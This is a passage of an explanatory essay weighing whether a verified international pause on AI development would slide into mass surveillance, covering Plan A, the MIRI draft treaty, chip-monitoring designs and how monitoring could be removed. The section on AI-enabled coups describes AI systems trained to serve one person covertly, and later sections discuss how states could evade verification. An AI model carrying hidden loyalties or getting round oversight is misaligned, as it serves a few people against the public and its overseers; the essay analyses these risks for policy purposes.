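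The middle step looks the weakest, partly because Barnett's own examples count against it. The nuclear test ban, the bans on human cloning and Germany's nuclear phase-out all lasted without a world government or people having to wear cameras around their necks. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), a reply in the same debate, adds that regulation has almost eliminated human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, and that some of the strongest treaties and taboos cover biological weapons. Barnett can answer that none of these activities would make a country richer than the rest of the world combined. He may be right, but his case then depends on a forecast of how much wealth AI would create.

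Another reply, from a commenter on Barnett's essay, is that people and states would almost certainly give up the pause rather than accept totalitarian rule, so a pause would raise the risk of global totalitarianism only slightly. Barnett responded that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, that totalitarian states were enormously influential in the last century, and that governments have grown greatly over the last two centuries. This is good evidence that totalitarian government is possible, but weaker evidence that states would choose it to preserve a pause, since none of the regimes he names arose to enforce a ban on a technology.

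The reply is less convincing against gradual change. A government might never face one clear choice between ending the pause and becoming totalitarian. It could add a reporting duty, then lower the chip threshold, then require regular interviews with researchers, and each step might seem small compared with what the pause already required. Bostrom describes a similar drift, in which monitoring becomes easier and more convenient until surveillance is nearly complete. Rulers who already monitor their citizens closely would have less reason to object to these steps.

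States could also abandon the limits on training but keep the chip register for its other uses. And people who want the pause to succeed can take only limited comfort from the reply. If states gave up on the pause when enforcement became oppressive, development could resume just when a large stock of unused chips made resuming most dangerous.

Lasting surveillance of everyone would require all three steps, but a lasting registry or inspectorate would not. Some supporters of a pause want monitoring to continue. One told Barnett that he wanted continued restrictions and oversight "forever" for any systems that are not "pretty rigorously provably safe". A commenter on Belrose's essay objected that she had treated the pause as a temporary measure by some countries, when supporters intended it as a stopgap on the way to stronger international regulation. Similarly, the recombinant DNA moratorium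 ended quickly, but the safety guidelines that the US government issued in 1976 remained in force for decades. Those guidelines restricted laboratories and did not require monitoring of the general public.

Several of the critics' premises are empirical. Researchers can measure how fast training costs fall, and historians can check whether earlier inspectorates and emergency powers ended when the reasons for them ended. Only further research can show whether anyone can learn to judge the safety of a powerful AI system. There is little direct evidence about what states would do if enforcing a pause became oppressive. How much risk of tyranny to accept in exchange for a lower risk of extinction is a value judgment.

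Bostrom returned to the dangers of a pause in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which asks when superintelligence would best serve people alive now, many of whom will otherwise die of age or disease. He has said he would not call this focus on people alive now the correct ethical stance, or endorse it all things considered. His list of ways a pause could go wrong includes a strong control apparatus that shifts the future in a more totalitarian direction. He says an internationally enforced ban "might also present some risk" of this, which is much more cautious than Barnett's conclusion. He also warns that if enforcement is weak, development could continue in secret or in the least cooperative states.

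*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also describes how a pause could continue indefinitely even if safety improved. Healthy people who are not very old may prefer to wait some decades for superintelligence, because they have time to let the risk fall first. If such people always controlled the decision, each new group could postpone superintelligence again for the same reason. Competition would normally prevent this, but Bostrom worries more about an international body with broad discretion over timing. The MIRI draft would create such a body, and its two founding members would have to agree before anyone could relax the limits.

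Bostrom thinks more limited agreements might reduce some of these risks. If American and Chinese projects were close to building dangerous systems at the same time, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centers were idle. Inspectors could miss smaller clusters, but they wouldn't need a register of every chip or files on researchers.

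## The case that chip monitoring is ordinary arms control and the smaller danger

Defenders of a verified pause answer critics with two independent arguments. They argue that the monitoring would be narrow, because inspectors would watch industrial chips in large buildings and leave ordinary people alone. They also argue that AI development without a pause threatens freedom more than the monitoring does.

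### What Plan A would regulate

The blogger Scott Alexander argues that the monitoring would be narrow in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). He is defending Plan A, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Alexander wrote some of the scenario, though he isn't listed as a co-author.

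Plan A is mostly a managed slowdown, with a pause near the end. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would first locate the world's AI chips. The planners think the countries could find 98.5% of them. The countries would move these chips into licensed data centers that both could audit, then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems matched the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment before anyone built superintelligence.

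Alexander lists the rules for chips:

- Chip factories would register with the government and admit inspectors.
- Buyers would do the same, and would need permission to resell chips.
- Data centers would register, admit inspectors and prove that they were secure against cyberattack.
- Data centers that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed.
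- Chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that let either the United States or China halt their work at any time.

Alexander expects these rules to move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory strictness in America to the 95th. Chips might cost a few percent more, but the price of computing power falls by about 30% a year anyway. The monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data center, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Alexander also admits that the plan would restrict freedom, since after 2030 it would forbid companies to train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

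He is answering unnamed critics who called the plan an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". The technology writer Ramez Naam made a similar objection, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Naam concluded that the plan's restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He accepts that the planners mean to prevent authoritarianism, but calls their proposals "profoundly authoritarian".

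Barnett's argument is different because he was concerned with a pause that lasts for decades, and on this point Alexander partly agrees with him. Alexander writes in his introduction to Plan A that completely stopping the improvement of chips and algorithms could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". The plan therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or two. Alexander's case for narrowness applies to a regime of that length, and gives much less support to the MIRI draft, which has no end date.

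### Medicines, uranium and chips

Alexander compares the rules to the American system for controlled medicines, such as the anxiety drug Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. The system annoys doctors and patients, but a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14, and the country has not become a police state. He contrasts this with the ban on cocaine, which led to police raids without warning, street searches, and drug cartels.

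The medicine rules suggest that a government can supervise a supply chain without supervising everyone, though the database at the end of that chain records individual patients. The cocaine ban is also relevant because policing becomes harsher when a black market is lucrative. AI chips already have a black market, and a ban on large training runs would probably make unregistered chips more valuable.

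The nuclear comparison is closer in some respects. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that all but ten states have promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. These states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, including material for nuclear energy. Inspectors take measurements, check the layout of facilities and keep them under surveillance. A chip registry with declared, inspected data centers would work in much the same way. Chips' civilian uses alone don't rule out the comparison, since uranium has civilian uses too.

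The difference is that chip inspectors need to know more about that use. An inspector can measure the uranium at a power plant and find out whether any is missing without seeing anyone's messages. Counting chips shows only that they are still there. To tell whether the chips are training a forbidden model, an inspector needs some evidence of what they are computing, and those computations may involve private conversations, trade secrets or government documents.

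Defenders can reply that inspectors might rely on coarse signs, such as power use and network traffic, and never read the data. Alexander adds that AI users have little privacy to lose. OpenAI banned a user over violent scenarios months before the user killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. About a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities. Plan A would require consumer AI services to keep no user data, which would largely prevent such reviews.

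That would be a real gain for privacy, but a government could adopt the chip rules without it. Alexander has a similar worry about Plan A's ban on open-weight models. The plan would make companies publish their algorithms to keep power dispersed, but he admits that a less idealistic government might pass the ban without the publication rule.

His list of downsides also leaves out some of the plan's most intrusive monitoring, which would apply to the wider economy. In the 2030s, Plan A would restrict AI-assisted economic growth to special zones under heavy monitoring by all parties, so that neither country could secretly outgrow the other or build new weapons. Tom Davidson of Forethought points out in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that these zones would contain the robots and the chip factories, and eventually most of the physical economy. "Industrial chips in large buildings" is a fair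 description of how Plan A starts, but in its later stages the parties would be monitoring much of what the world produces.

### Watching people as well as chips

Other proposals call for monitoring people from the beginning. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose "whole-lab inspection." American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies, where they could question employees and read their messages, work logs and code. They could also have AI agents search company files for violations.

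Governments could do this now, without waiting years for monitoring devices that a hostile state can't fool. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes. They compare their proposal to the inspection of banks and nuclear plants, and to the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's warheads. But the warhead inspectors counted objects and didn't need to read the weapons designers' correspondence.

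The proposals differ most in how they treat researchers:

| Proposal | What inspectors would watch | What researchers would face |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Chip factories, chip buyers, data centers and, later, special economic zones | A duty on companies to publish AI research |
| Whole-lab inspection | Leading AI companies, their data centers and chip makers' sales records | Inspectors who read their messages and question them |
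| MIRI draft | Every cluster above 16 H100s, chip factories and sales | Interviews, employment tracking and bans on some topics |

MIRI also wants researchers to know that they risk arrest if they cross the agreed red lines, even if they move to a country outside the agreement. MIRI would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from traveling to certain states, and fund safer research jobs for former AI developers. Some of this has nuclear precedents. The United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research, as Scher and colleagues note. But few people outside government needed to design a nuclear weapon, whereas companies and universities all over the world do machine-learning research for ordinary purposes.

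Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. They also argue that monitoring these people would avoid worse surveillance later. Each year, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third. If that continued, home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues consider it morally undesirable to monitor those. This is a good reply, but anyone who accepts it can no longer claim that the monitoring covers only chips.

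Plan A would do nearly the opposite and have researchers share their work openly, partly so that rivals and the public could check it. When a commenter on the announcement called for limits on what researchers may tell one another, a defender of the plan replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks. The disadvantage is that secret projects can read the research too.

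### How a few people could seize power with AI

Besides the tracking of researchers, Scher and colleagues admit that centralized AI infrastructure and the monitoring of training runs could help an authoritarian government. But they consider the present course more dangerous because a private company, perhaps working with a government, would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If it were aligned, they expect that "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it, and that few mechanisms would exist to prevent permanent authoritarian rule.

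They do not derive that number. The most detailed account of how such a small group could take over comes from Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs many people to cooperate, above all soldiers and officials, and enough of them may refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would weaken that protection. The report describes three risk factors:

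- **Loyalty to a leader.** A president or general could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only him.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company could train systems to serve him covertly. Governments might then install them without knowing about it.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group might have AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking, planning or designing weapons. This could happen because one project is well ahead of the rest, or because only a few people inside the leading project can use its best systems.

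The group could then use military AI to take power by force. It could also use AI to help with a conventional coup, or to dismantle democratic checks gradually while keeping the outward forms of government.

This analysis concerns a technology that doesn't fully exist, so it can show that the danger is plausible but not how likely it is. It also doesn't show that ten people or fewer would hold control by default. The small gaps between the leading American companies would limit any one company's power unless its lead suddenly became decisive. That could happen in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems.

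The report's proposed safeguards against a coup include rules on the legitimate use of AI, audits to find hidden loyalties, better security, more transparency and wider access to the strongest systems. None of them requires a halt, so a critic could take the danger of a coup seriously and still oppose a pause. The report also discusses how to protect a centralized AI project against a coup. MIRI would need such protection for the globally monitored project it envisions, since whoever captured that project would have no rival.

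### Whether a pause avoids the danger or postpones it

Unless a pause is permanent, the danger that a few people will control superintelligence returns when the pause ends. MIRI argues that governments would have had time to prepare by then. That seems plausible if they use the time well and the pause ends by choice, but the pause may end because the agreement collapses.

Alexander regards collapse as the biggest risk of going too slowly. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and he says the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. These precedents may reassure people who fear permanent monitoring, but they also suggest the pause might not hold.

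A collapse could be more dangerous than no pause at all. Under Plan A, governments would hold back progress in software from about 2030, while companies went on building data centers. Davidson calculates from the planners' figures that total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If it would have taken a year in 2030, then:

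Collapse in 2033: 10^2 times the compute, 5^2 = 25 times faster, about two weeks

Collapse in 2040: 10^4 times the compute, 5^4 = 625 times faster, about 14 hours

A project that secretly broke the agreement could have superintelligence before anyone else reacted. Its leaders would then have the kind of power that MIRI doesn't want a few people to hold.

Plan A tries to deter this by putting each country's data centers where the other could destroy them or switch them off. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because destroying the rival's data centers would mean losing its own, and the cheater might already have copied its models elsewhere. He also worries about who would win a race after a collapse. By 2040, China's share of the world's computing power would have risen from 8% to 20%, while the American share would have fallen from 80% to 35%. He thinks a decisive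 Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. He is still sympathetic to the plan overall, and expects it to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the chance of such a victory.

Davidson leans towards the opposite arrangement, in which governments stop building chips and data centers and let software improve slowly. If this went badly, they could still add computing power later, but they would be very reluctant to destroy existing data centers. The production caps in the MIRI draft could serve the same purpose.

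### If misalignment seems unlikely

Many defenders of a pause assume that humans could lose control of AI. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, for instance, sets aside objections from people who consider that danger silly. Someone who thinks misalignment unlikely needs a different reason to accept monitoring. Leaving aside the benefits that a delay would cost, monitoring makes catastrophe less likely overall if:

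reduction in the risk of AI takeover + reduction in the risk that a few people seize power > risk of tyranny that the monitoring adds

For the skeptic, the first term is close to zero, so monitoring is worthwhile only if the second exceeds the third. The danger of monitoring should be weighed against only the danger that a pause would remove, whereas MIRI weighs it against the whole danger of unpaused development. Suppose, for illustration, that an unpaused race had a 10% chance of ending in rule by a few people, and that a pause would lower this to 8%, a gain of two percentage points. The skeptic should then accept monitoring if it added one point of risk but reject it if it added three. Someone who also expected the pause to cut the risk of an AI takeover by five points would favor monitoring in both cases.

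Yet doubts about misalignment also strengthen the argument about power, because a small group can rule through AI only if the AI obeys it. People who expect alignment to be easy and superintelligence to come soon should therefore worry more than MIRI does about who controls it.

Much then depends on whether superintelligence is coming soon. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says he would side with the plan's critics if he were confident that AI was "normal technology". If he were confident that superintelligence would arrive by 2030, he would be closer to the planners. He doesn't know which is true. Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon, but agrees that anyone who doesn't should oppose Plan A. Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff and a real risk of losing control.

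Buterin suggests that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that people would honor the agreement, because they have ignored earlier warnings.

A skeptic also has more to lose from a pause that fails. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up could do little further harm. But if the risk were 10% and progress would otherwise have been gradual, a pause that left a large overhang and then collapsed could make things much worse.

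People who fear a seizure of power more than misalignment therefore have better reasons to support inspectors inside the leading companies, audits for secret loyalties and public records of large training runs than to support a register of every cluster above 16 chips. Another argument for them, from Choussat and Khoja, is that if AI causes a crisis before governments have any oversight, officials will fall back on emergency measures, so a mild intervention now could prevent "massive overreach later". That argument doesn't depend on misalignment, but it does require the skeptic to expect some kind of crisis.

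## The case for monitoring that is narrow and can be removed

Whether monitoring outlasts a pause may depend on how engineers build it. An inspector who learns only that a company kept the rule has little information worth keeping after the pause, and technicians can take a sensor off a power cable in minutes. People who make this argument accept that verification has risks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that careless verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and centralize information and power. They hope to prevent this through design.

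Narrow monitoring isn't necessarily removable, though. Governments could refuse to switch off a system even if it had protected everyone's secrets for ten years. Researchers seem to have worked much more on making monitoring narrow than on removing it. For example, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list 35 measures that a halt might use in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the critic Matthew Barnett.) They write that a halt must consider "reversibility once safety is assured", but give no plan for removing any of the measures. They also concede that the measures would greatly expand international authority over AI.

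### Six ways to check on an AI project

Baker and colleagues describe six methods of verification. Each could in principle check a whole agreement on its own, and a cheater would find it harder to fool several at once.

One method uses security features inside the chip. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which can then log what the chip does. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data they keep secret from each other. With both, a chip could sign certificates stating which code and data produced a model. This method gives the clearest view of the computation, but Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips would withstand a hostile state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such technology in 2024. Engineers usually can't repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000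 each would cost $120 billion.

Two methods use separate devices that technicians could attach to existing chips. Network taps copy some of the data that passes between chips or servers, so that inspectors can compare it with what the operator declared. Analog sensors measure quantities such as power use. Inspectors use these readings to estimate how much computing the chips did and check whether the declared work accounts for it, while trusted computers rerun parts of that work. The estimates are imprecise, so a small violation could fall within the margin of error. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign the networking hardware next to the chips.

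The last three methods are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and ordinary national espionage, all of which rely on people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a large violation would probably require many people to keep quiet. The number of people needed could shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Baker and colleagues propose four main guardrails:

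- Inspectors would oversee only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months.
- Operators would submit their models, data and code through technology that lets inspectors test them without copying them.
- Both sides would vet the taps and sensors, which should have simple, open designs and physical limits on what they can transmit.
- Where a device can also stop a chip from working, several parties would have to approve its use.

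They also decline to recommend research on better lie detectors, which would make interviews more reliable but would be easy to abuse.

The first guardrail does the most to keep monitoring narrow, but it would not work for every pause. Suppose someone runs 2,000 H100s for three months at 40% of their peak speed:

2,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds = 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is six times the size at which the MIRI draft would ban training, so Baker and colleagues' methods would suit a pause on systems near the frontier better than MIRI's stricter version. However good the devices are, the number of people and machines monitored depends on where the treaty sets its limit.

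The fourth guardrail matters because chip features that report how much compute a training run used, and where, could also enforce policy, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

### One check from start to finish

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, contains the most concrete design for a narrow check. The design relies on hashes, which are short strings that a computer calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, a slight change gives a different one, and nobody can practically work back from the hash to the data. An operator can therefore commit to a record by handing over its hash, without revealing the record itself.

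Suppose a company runs an AI model in a monitored data center, and a rival government wants to confirm that the chips are running the model for users and not training a new one.

1. A user's request reaches a group of chips over a cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A tap on the cable hashes all the traffic without interpreting it.
2. The company and the rival government both receive the hashes. The company calculates them again from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else, and keeps the traffic itself.
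3. Later, the rival government picks some of the hashes at random. The company must feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own building.
4. These computers check the data against the hashes. They then run the declared model on the same input and compare the new answer with the recorded one.
5. At least three sets of computers do this separately. The company trusts one set, the rival government another and a third party the last. If they agree, a minimal result leaves the building, perhaps only the hashes that passed.

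If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the company has failed the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, or the computers' results don't match each other, officials have to investigate, because the cause could be a technical fault. Exact reruns are possible, but the company must record details such as the chip type, the software version and how many requests the chips handled at once. It needs these records because AI chips round their numbers, and the order in which they add them changes the rounding.

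Random samples can be enough because the number of checks depends on the share of work that breaks the rule, not on the total. Suppose 1% of a company's workloads are forbidden and the computers recognize every forbidden one that they see. The chance that 300 random checks miss them all is:

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

If only 0.1% were forbidden, it would take about 3,000 checks to reach the same confidence, still very few for a data center that handles millions of requests a day. This assumes that the checks recognize forbidden work perfectly, which is optimistic. But Cankaya points out that a state that wants to keep its cheating secret must pass every check.

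Training is harder to monitor than use. A tap at the edge of a few hundred chips can capture requests and answers, but training produces heavier traffic. To monitor it, Cankaya would need either a much larger monitored group or taps that sample very fast optical links. Engineers haven't yet shown that such taps are practical at scale. For a pause, it may be enough to show that permitted use accounts for all the traffic leaving the chips.

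*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a similar system. Sealed computers would sit in a neutral data center that the parties build and secure together, and the sensitive data would be "verifiably deleted" after each check. Harack and colleagues argue that this avoids centralizing power because operators keep control of their own hardware and data.

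That is a good answer to the worry about who holds the data, but it is less convincing on what inspectors might later use the system for. Cankaya wants the evidence to identify every piece of AI work, so that inspectors can check almost any rule, including a ban on using AI for fraud or covert influence campaigns. He would also like them to recheck old records with better software. Harack and colleagues suggest that companies could use the same equipment to prove that they obey European or national law. These ideas would get more value from an expensive installation, but they would also give governments reasons to keep it after the pause, and using it for new purposes would require only new software.

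Both designs let the two sides examine the inspection software before it runs. This protects each government from the other, but it doesn't protect their citizens if both governments want to use the monitoring for a new purpose. The parties could limit the purpose further by fixing the test in advance, so that the sealed computers can report only whether the chips were training a model. Baker and colleagues note that fixed tests require foresight that is hard to achieve, because nobody can adapt the tests when a cheater finds a new trick.

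### What engineers have built so far

The methods governments could use soonest are mostly the more intrusive ones. Barnett and colleagues give high ratings for technical readiness to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers, protecting whistleblowers, spying and tracking key researchers. They give low ratings to monitoring through chip features and to automated auditors, which might catch violations while preserving privacy. If governments agreed to a pause in a crisis, they would probably begin with inspectors, interviews and files on people, and add the narrower equipment later if they still wanted to pay for it.

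Some components of the narrower equipment already exist. Nvidia sells chips with confidential computing, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Stock exchanges and telephone companies use network taps. Cankaya has exactly reproduced the output of a small model, Qwen3 4B. But Harack and colleagues know of no system that keeps computations secret while proving exactly what they were. They also list a plan for the neutral data center among the work still to do.

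Small trials are under way. The hardware engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot with network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. These are the developers' own descriptions, and one rack is far smaller than a data center with 100,000 chips.

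Harack and colleagues think attached devices could be ready in as little as several months of focused work, but new chip features would need several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips. Cruder measures might be quicker. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that, with a year's preparation, governments could securely remove the fast links that chips need for training.

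### What each design leaves behind

The six methods would leave different things behind. The table's entries are inferences from how the methods work.

| Method | What would remain when the pause ended | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | The feature, for the life of the chip, and the keys that control it | New keys, new software or new chips |
| Network taps | Devices on cables, the verifier's hashes and the operator's stored traffic | Technicians unplug the taps and the operator erases the traffic |
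| Analog sensors | Meters, power records and the computers that analyze them | Technicians remove the equipment |
| Whistleblower programs | An office, its files and a law protecting informants | Legislators repeal the law, though they might want to keep it |
| Interviews | Transcripts and files on researchers | Inspectors stop asking and destroy the files |
| National intelligence | Sources, methods and files | Agencies stop, but outsiders can't confirm it |

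With Cankaya's taps, the rival government holds only hashes, which become practically worthless once the company erases its traffic. Nobody has to trust the rival government to delete the traffic data, because it never had the data. The company's own government could still order the company to keep the traffic, so the protection is weaker against that government than against the rival.

Attached devices can be unplugged, but they also require monitoring of the people around them. In Cankaya's design, monitors continuously watch who enters the data center and which machines they touch. The taps could be removed in a day, but years of records about the technicians would remain.

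A chip feature is harder to remove, and its effect after the pause depends mostly on who holds the cryptographic keys. In one version Baker and colleagues describe, chips slow themselves down unless they regularly receive a digitally signed license confirming that they follow the rules. If the licensing body simply closed at the end of the pause, the chips would slow down, so their owners would have a strong reason to keep it running.

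Judging from how such licenses work, engineers could choose the opposite default and let a chip return to full speed when its last license expires. But a cheater could then free the chips by blocking new licenses. A compromise would be a lock that stays on when licenses stop but lapses on a date fixed at manufacture. Cheaters would then have to wait for that date or break the chip's clock. If the pause had to run longer than planned, the parties would need a secure way to extend the lock.

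Baker and colleagues suggest a milder kind of license that gives the verifier "visibility but not veto power". A small set of the operator's own chips would grant the licenses, and the verifier would monitor every message to and from them. When the pause ended, the verifier would stop watching, and the operator would already hold the keys. But during the pause, the operator could license a forbidden run, which the verifier would know about but couldn't block.

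The parties could also avoid most monitoring of computation by stopping the production of new AI chips. Barnett and colleagues argue that rival states could easily verify this themselves, because the factories are few, large and expensive. The moratorium would leave no taps in data centers and few records about anyone. But it would also halt the supply of chips for harmless uses, and existing chips could still be used to train AI. Barnett and colleagues think it could still delay dangerous AI by decades if governments acted soon enough.

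### A plan for taking the monitoring apart

The technical literature describes several parts of a plan for removing the monitoring. Combining them into a procedure for ending a pause is an inference, as is much of the detail below.

**Deleting records.** Harack and colleagues have the neutral data center delete sensitive data after each check, so relatively little would accumulate there. Cankaya describes how to prove that a computer is empty. Inspectors fill its memory with random data that cannot be compressed, then require the computer to return pieces of it by a tight deadline. A computer that responds in time has no room for anything else. Wiping the working memory of a whole group of chips would take tens of minutes, and wiping their disks would take hours. Experiments with this method are at an early stage, and even a perfect wipe would not reveal copies made earlier. The parties would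 therefore have to keep sensitive data from spreading during the pause, whereas the MIRI draft would send all of it to two governments.

Harack and colleagues describe a data center that encrypts everything leaving it with two keys, one for each party, so that neither can read the data alone. The parties could encrypt an archive of the whole pause the same way. Either one could then make the archive permanently unreadable by destroying its own key, without relying on the other's promise to delete it. A guilty party could also destroy its key to hide evidence, so a neutral custodian might have to keep spare keys until a final audit.

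For enforcement, which actions require signatures matters as much as the number of keys. If disabling a chip requires both governments' signatures, neither can do it alone. But if every license requires both signatures, either government could keep slowing the other's chips after the pause by refusing to sign. The governments could prevent this by signing a permanent license at the start and leaving it with a custodian to release on the agreed date.

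The rights to enter buildings, demand documents and license AI training could expire under sunset clauses. These clauses would have to cover both the treaty and the national laws that carry it out. Otherwise, a government could remove every tap and later install new ones under the old law.

Some proposals would move chips into monitored buildings, and owners would need a right to take them back. Harack and colleagues note that a state leaving an agreement might seize whatever is on its territory, so chips kept in their owner's country would be easier to return. A treaty might also have to provide for replacing chips whose locks nobody could safely disable, and it should specify in advance who would pay. Returning all the chips at once could release a large compute overhang, so the parties would probably want to return them in stages.

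**Certifying the removal.** An outside body could inspect a random sample of data centers for leftover taps and check that the chips accept their final licenses. Harack and colleagues propose jointly run facilities where both sides examine hardware before it is installed, and the same facilities could examine it when it is removed. Baker and colleagues think states may trust a third party's good faith more than a rival's, but that a third party would lack a major state's intelligence capabilities. The certifiers could confirm that a tap was gone, but they couldn't rule out that an agency had kept a copy of the files or still had sources inside a company. They would also need access after the treaty ended, so their mandate should have its own end date.

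The plan would work best for attached hardware and for data that never left the operator's building. It would work least well for interview files and espionage, which an early pause would probably depend on most. Chip features fall in between. They could be in place before any pause, since Congress is already considering location checks, and ending the pause would not remove a feature that another law required.

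### Whether removable monitoring would hold during the pause

One objection to removable monitoring is that if technicians can unplug the taps in an afternoon when the pause ends, a government can order them to do it a year earlier. On-chip locks would be harder to remove, so someone worried mainly about cheating might want them.

Defenders of removable designs can answer that the devices are meant to make cheating visible. If a government cut the taps, the hashes would stop arriving and every other party would know. In Harack and colleagues' design for data centers inside shipping containers, a container that lost contact for too long would have to come back for inspection.

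How much good the warning does depends on how many chips the government has. Suppose it controls a million H100-equivalents and starts a run of 10^26 FLOP as soon as it cuts the taps:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (10^6 × 0.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10^5 seconds, or about three days

A run ten times as large would take about a month. Real projects would take longer because they need preparation and rarely use every chip, but other governments might still have only weeks to respond, and less if chips kept accumulating during the pause. The objection is therefore strongest against a long pause that lets companies keep building data centers.

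Chip locks could add time if they worked. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, and a state willing to abandon a treaty openly could assign its best engineers to break the locks without hiding the work. The locks would probably hold back companies and weaker states better than they would hold back the two powers that matter most. Those same companies and states would have the most trouble getting free of the locks after the pause.

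An agreement can also make leaving slow or risky without a permanent lock in anyone's chips. Harack and colleagues imagine one that allows AI development only in large data centers at known locations, but lets armed forces run finished models at secret locations. A state that began to leave would expose its development centers to attack but keep much of its military AI, so neither side would gain as much by striking first.

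A less threatening option would be to remove the equipment that chips need to train together. During the pause, the parties could store the fast cables and switches under joint seal, perhaps in a third country. A government that wanted to leave early would have to make or buy replacements before it could train efficiently, and the purchases might give others more warning. The custodian would return the equipment when the pause ended. This idea is an inference, and it would fail if training over slow connections became practical. But it would make leaving early much slower than unplugging a tap, and it would collect very little information.

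## Whether monitoring must spread to ever smaller computers

The narrow designs all depend on dangerous training needing many chips. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so this becomes less true every year. If it stopped being true, governments would have to search for smaller and smaller clusters or let the pause lapse. Much of the fear that a pause would lead to mass surveillance comes from the prospect of this widening search.

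### How a fixed limit weakens

Suppose better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by *g* each year. The time until the requirement has fallen by a factor *F* is:

years = log *F* ÷ log *g*

If efficiency tripled every year, work that takes 16 chips today would fit on one chip after about 2.5 years. A capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today, the level where the MIRI draft's ban begins, would take 10^22 FLOP after about 4.2 years, and the draft lets anyone do a run of that size without permission. If efficiency grew sixfold every year, these times would fall to about 1.5 and 2.6 years.

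A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does 10^22 FLOP in about nine and a half months. So even at the slower rate, a project that now needs 320 H100s for three months could run on one chip in an office four years later.

Peter Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that officials could respond to algorithmic progress by lowering the training threshold in monitored data centers, but that people could eventually train dangerous systems on clusters nobody monitors. He thinks limits on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a system. He also considers algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse. Governments could therefore tighten a limit during a pause, but they could not safely loosen it again while the danger lasted.

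The compute needed could also fall suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed fell about sevenfold from the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models. That was roughly two years of ordinary progress at once, and another such drop might come with little warning.

Monitoring might also spread to small computers because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. If somebody built a dangerous model and copies got out, officials would have to watch every small cluster that could run it. The largest open models are only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary disk drive, so nobody could prove that every copy was gone. Peter Barnett concludes that preventing the training would be much cheaper. Even people who mainly fear surveillance therefore have a reason to prefer an early pause to a late one.

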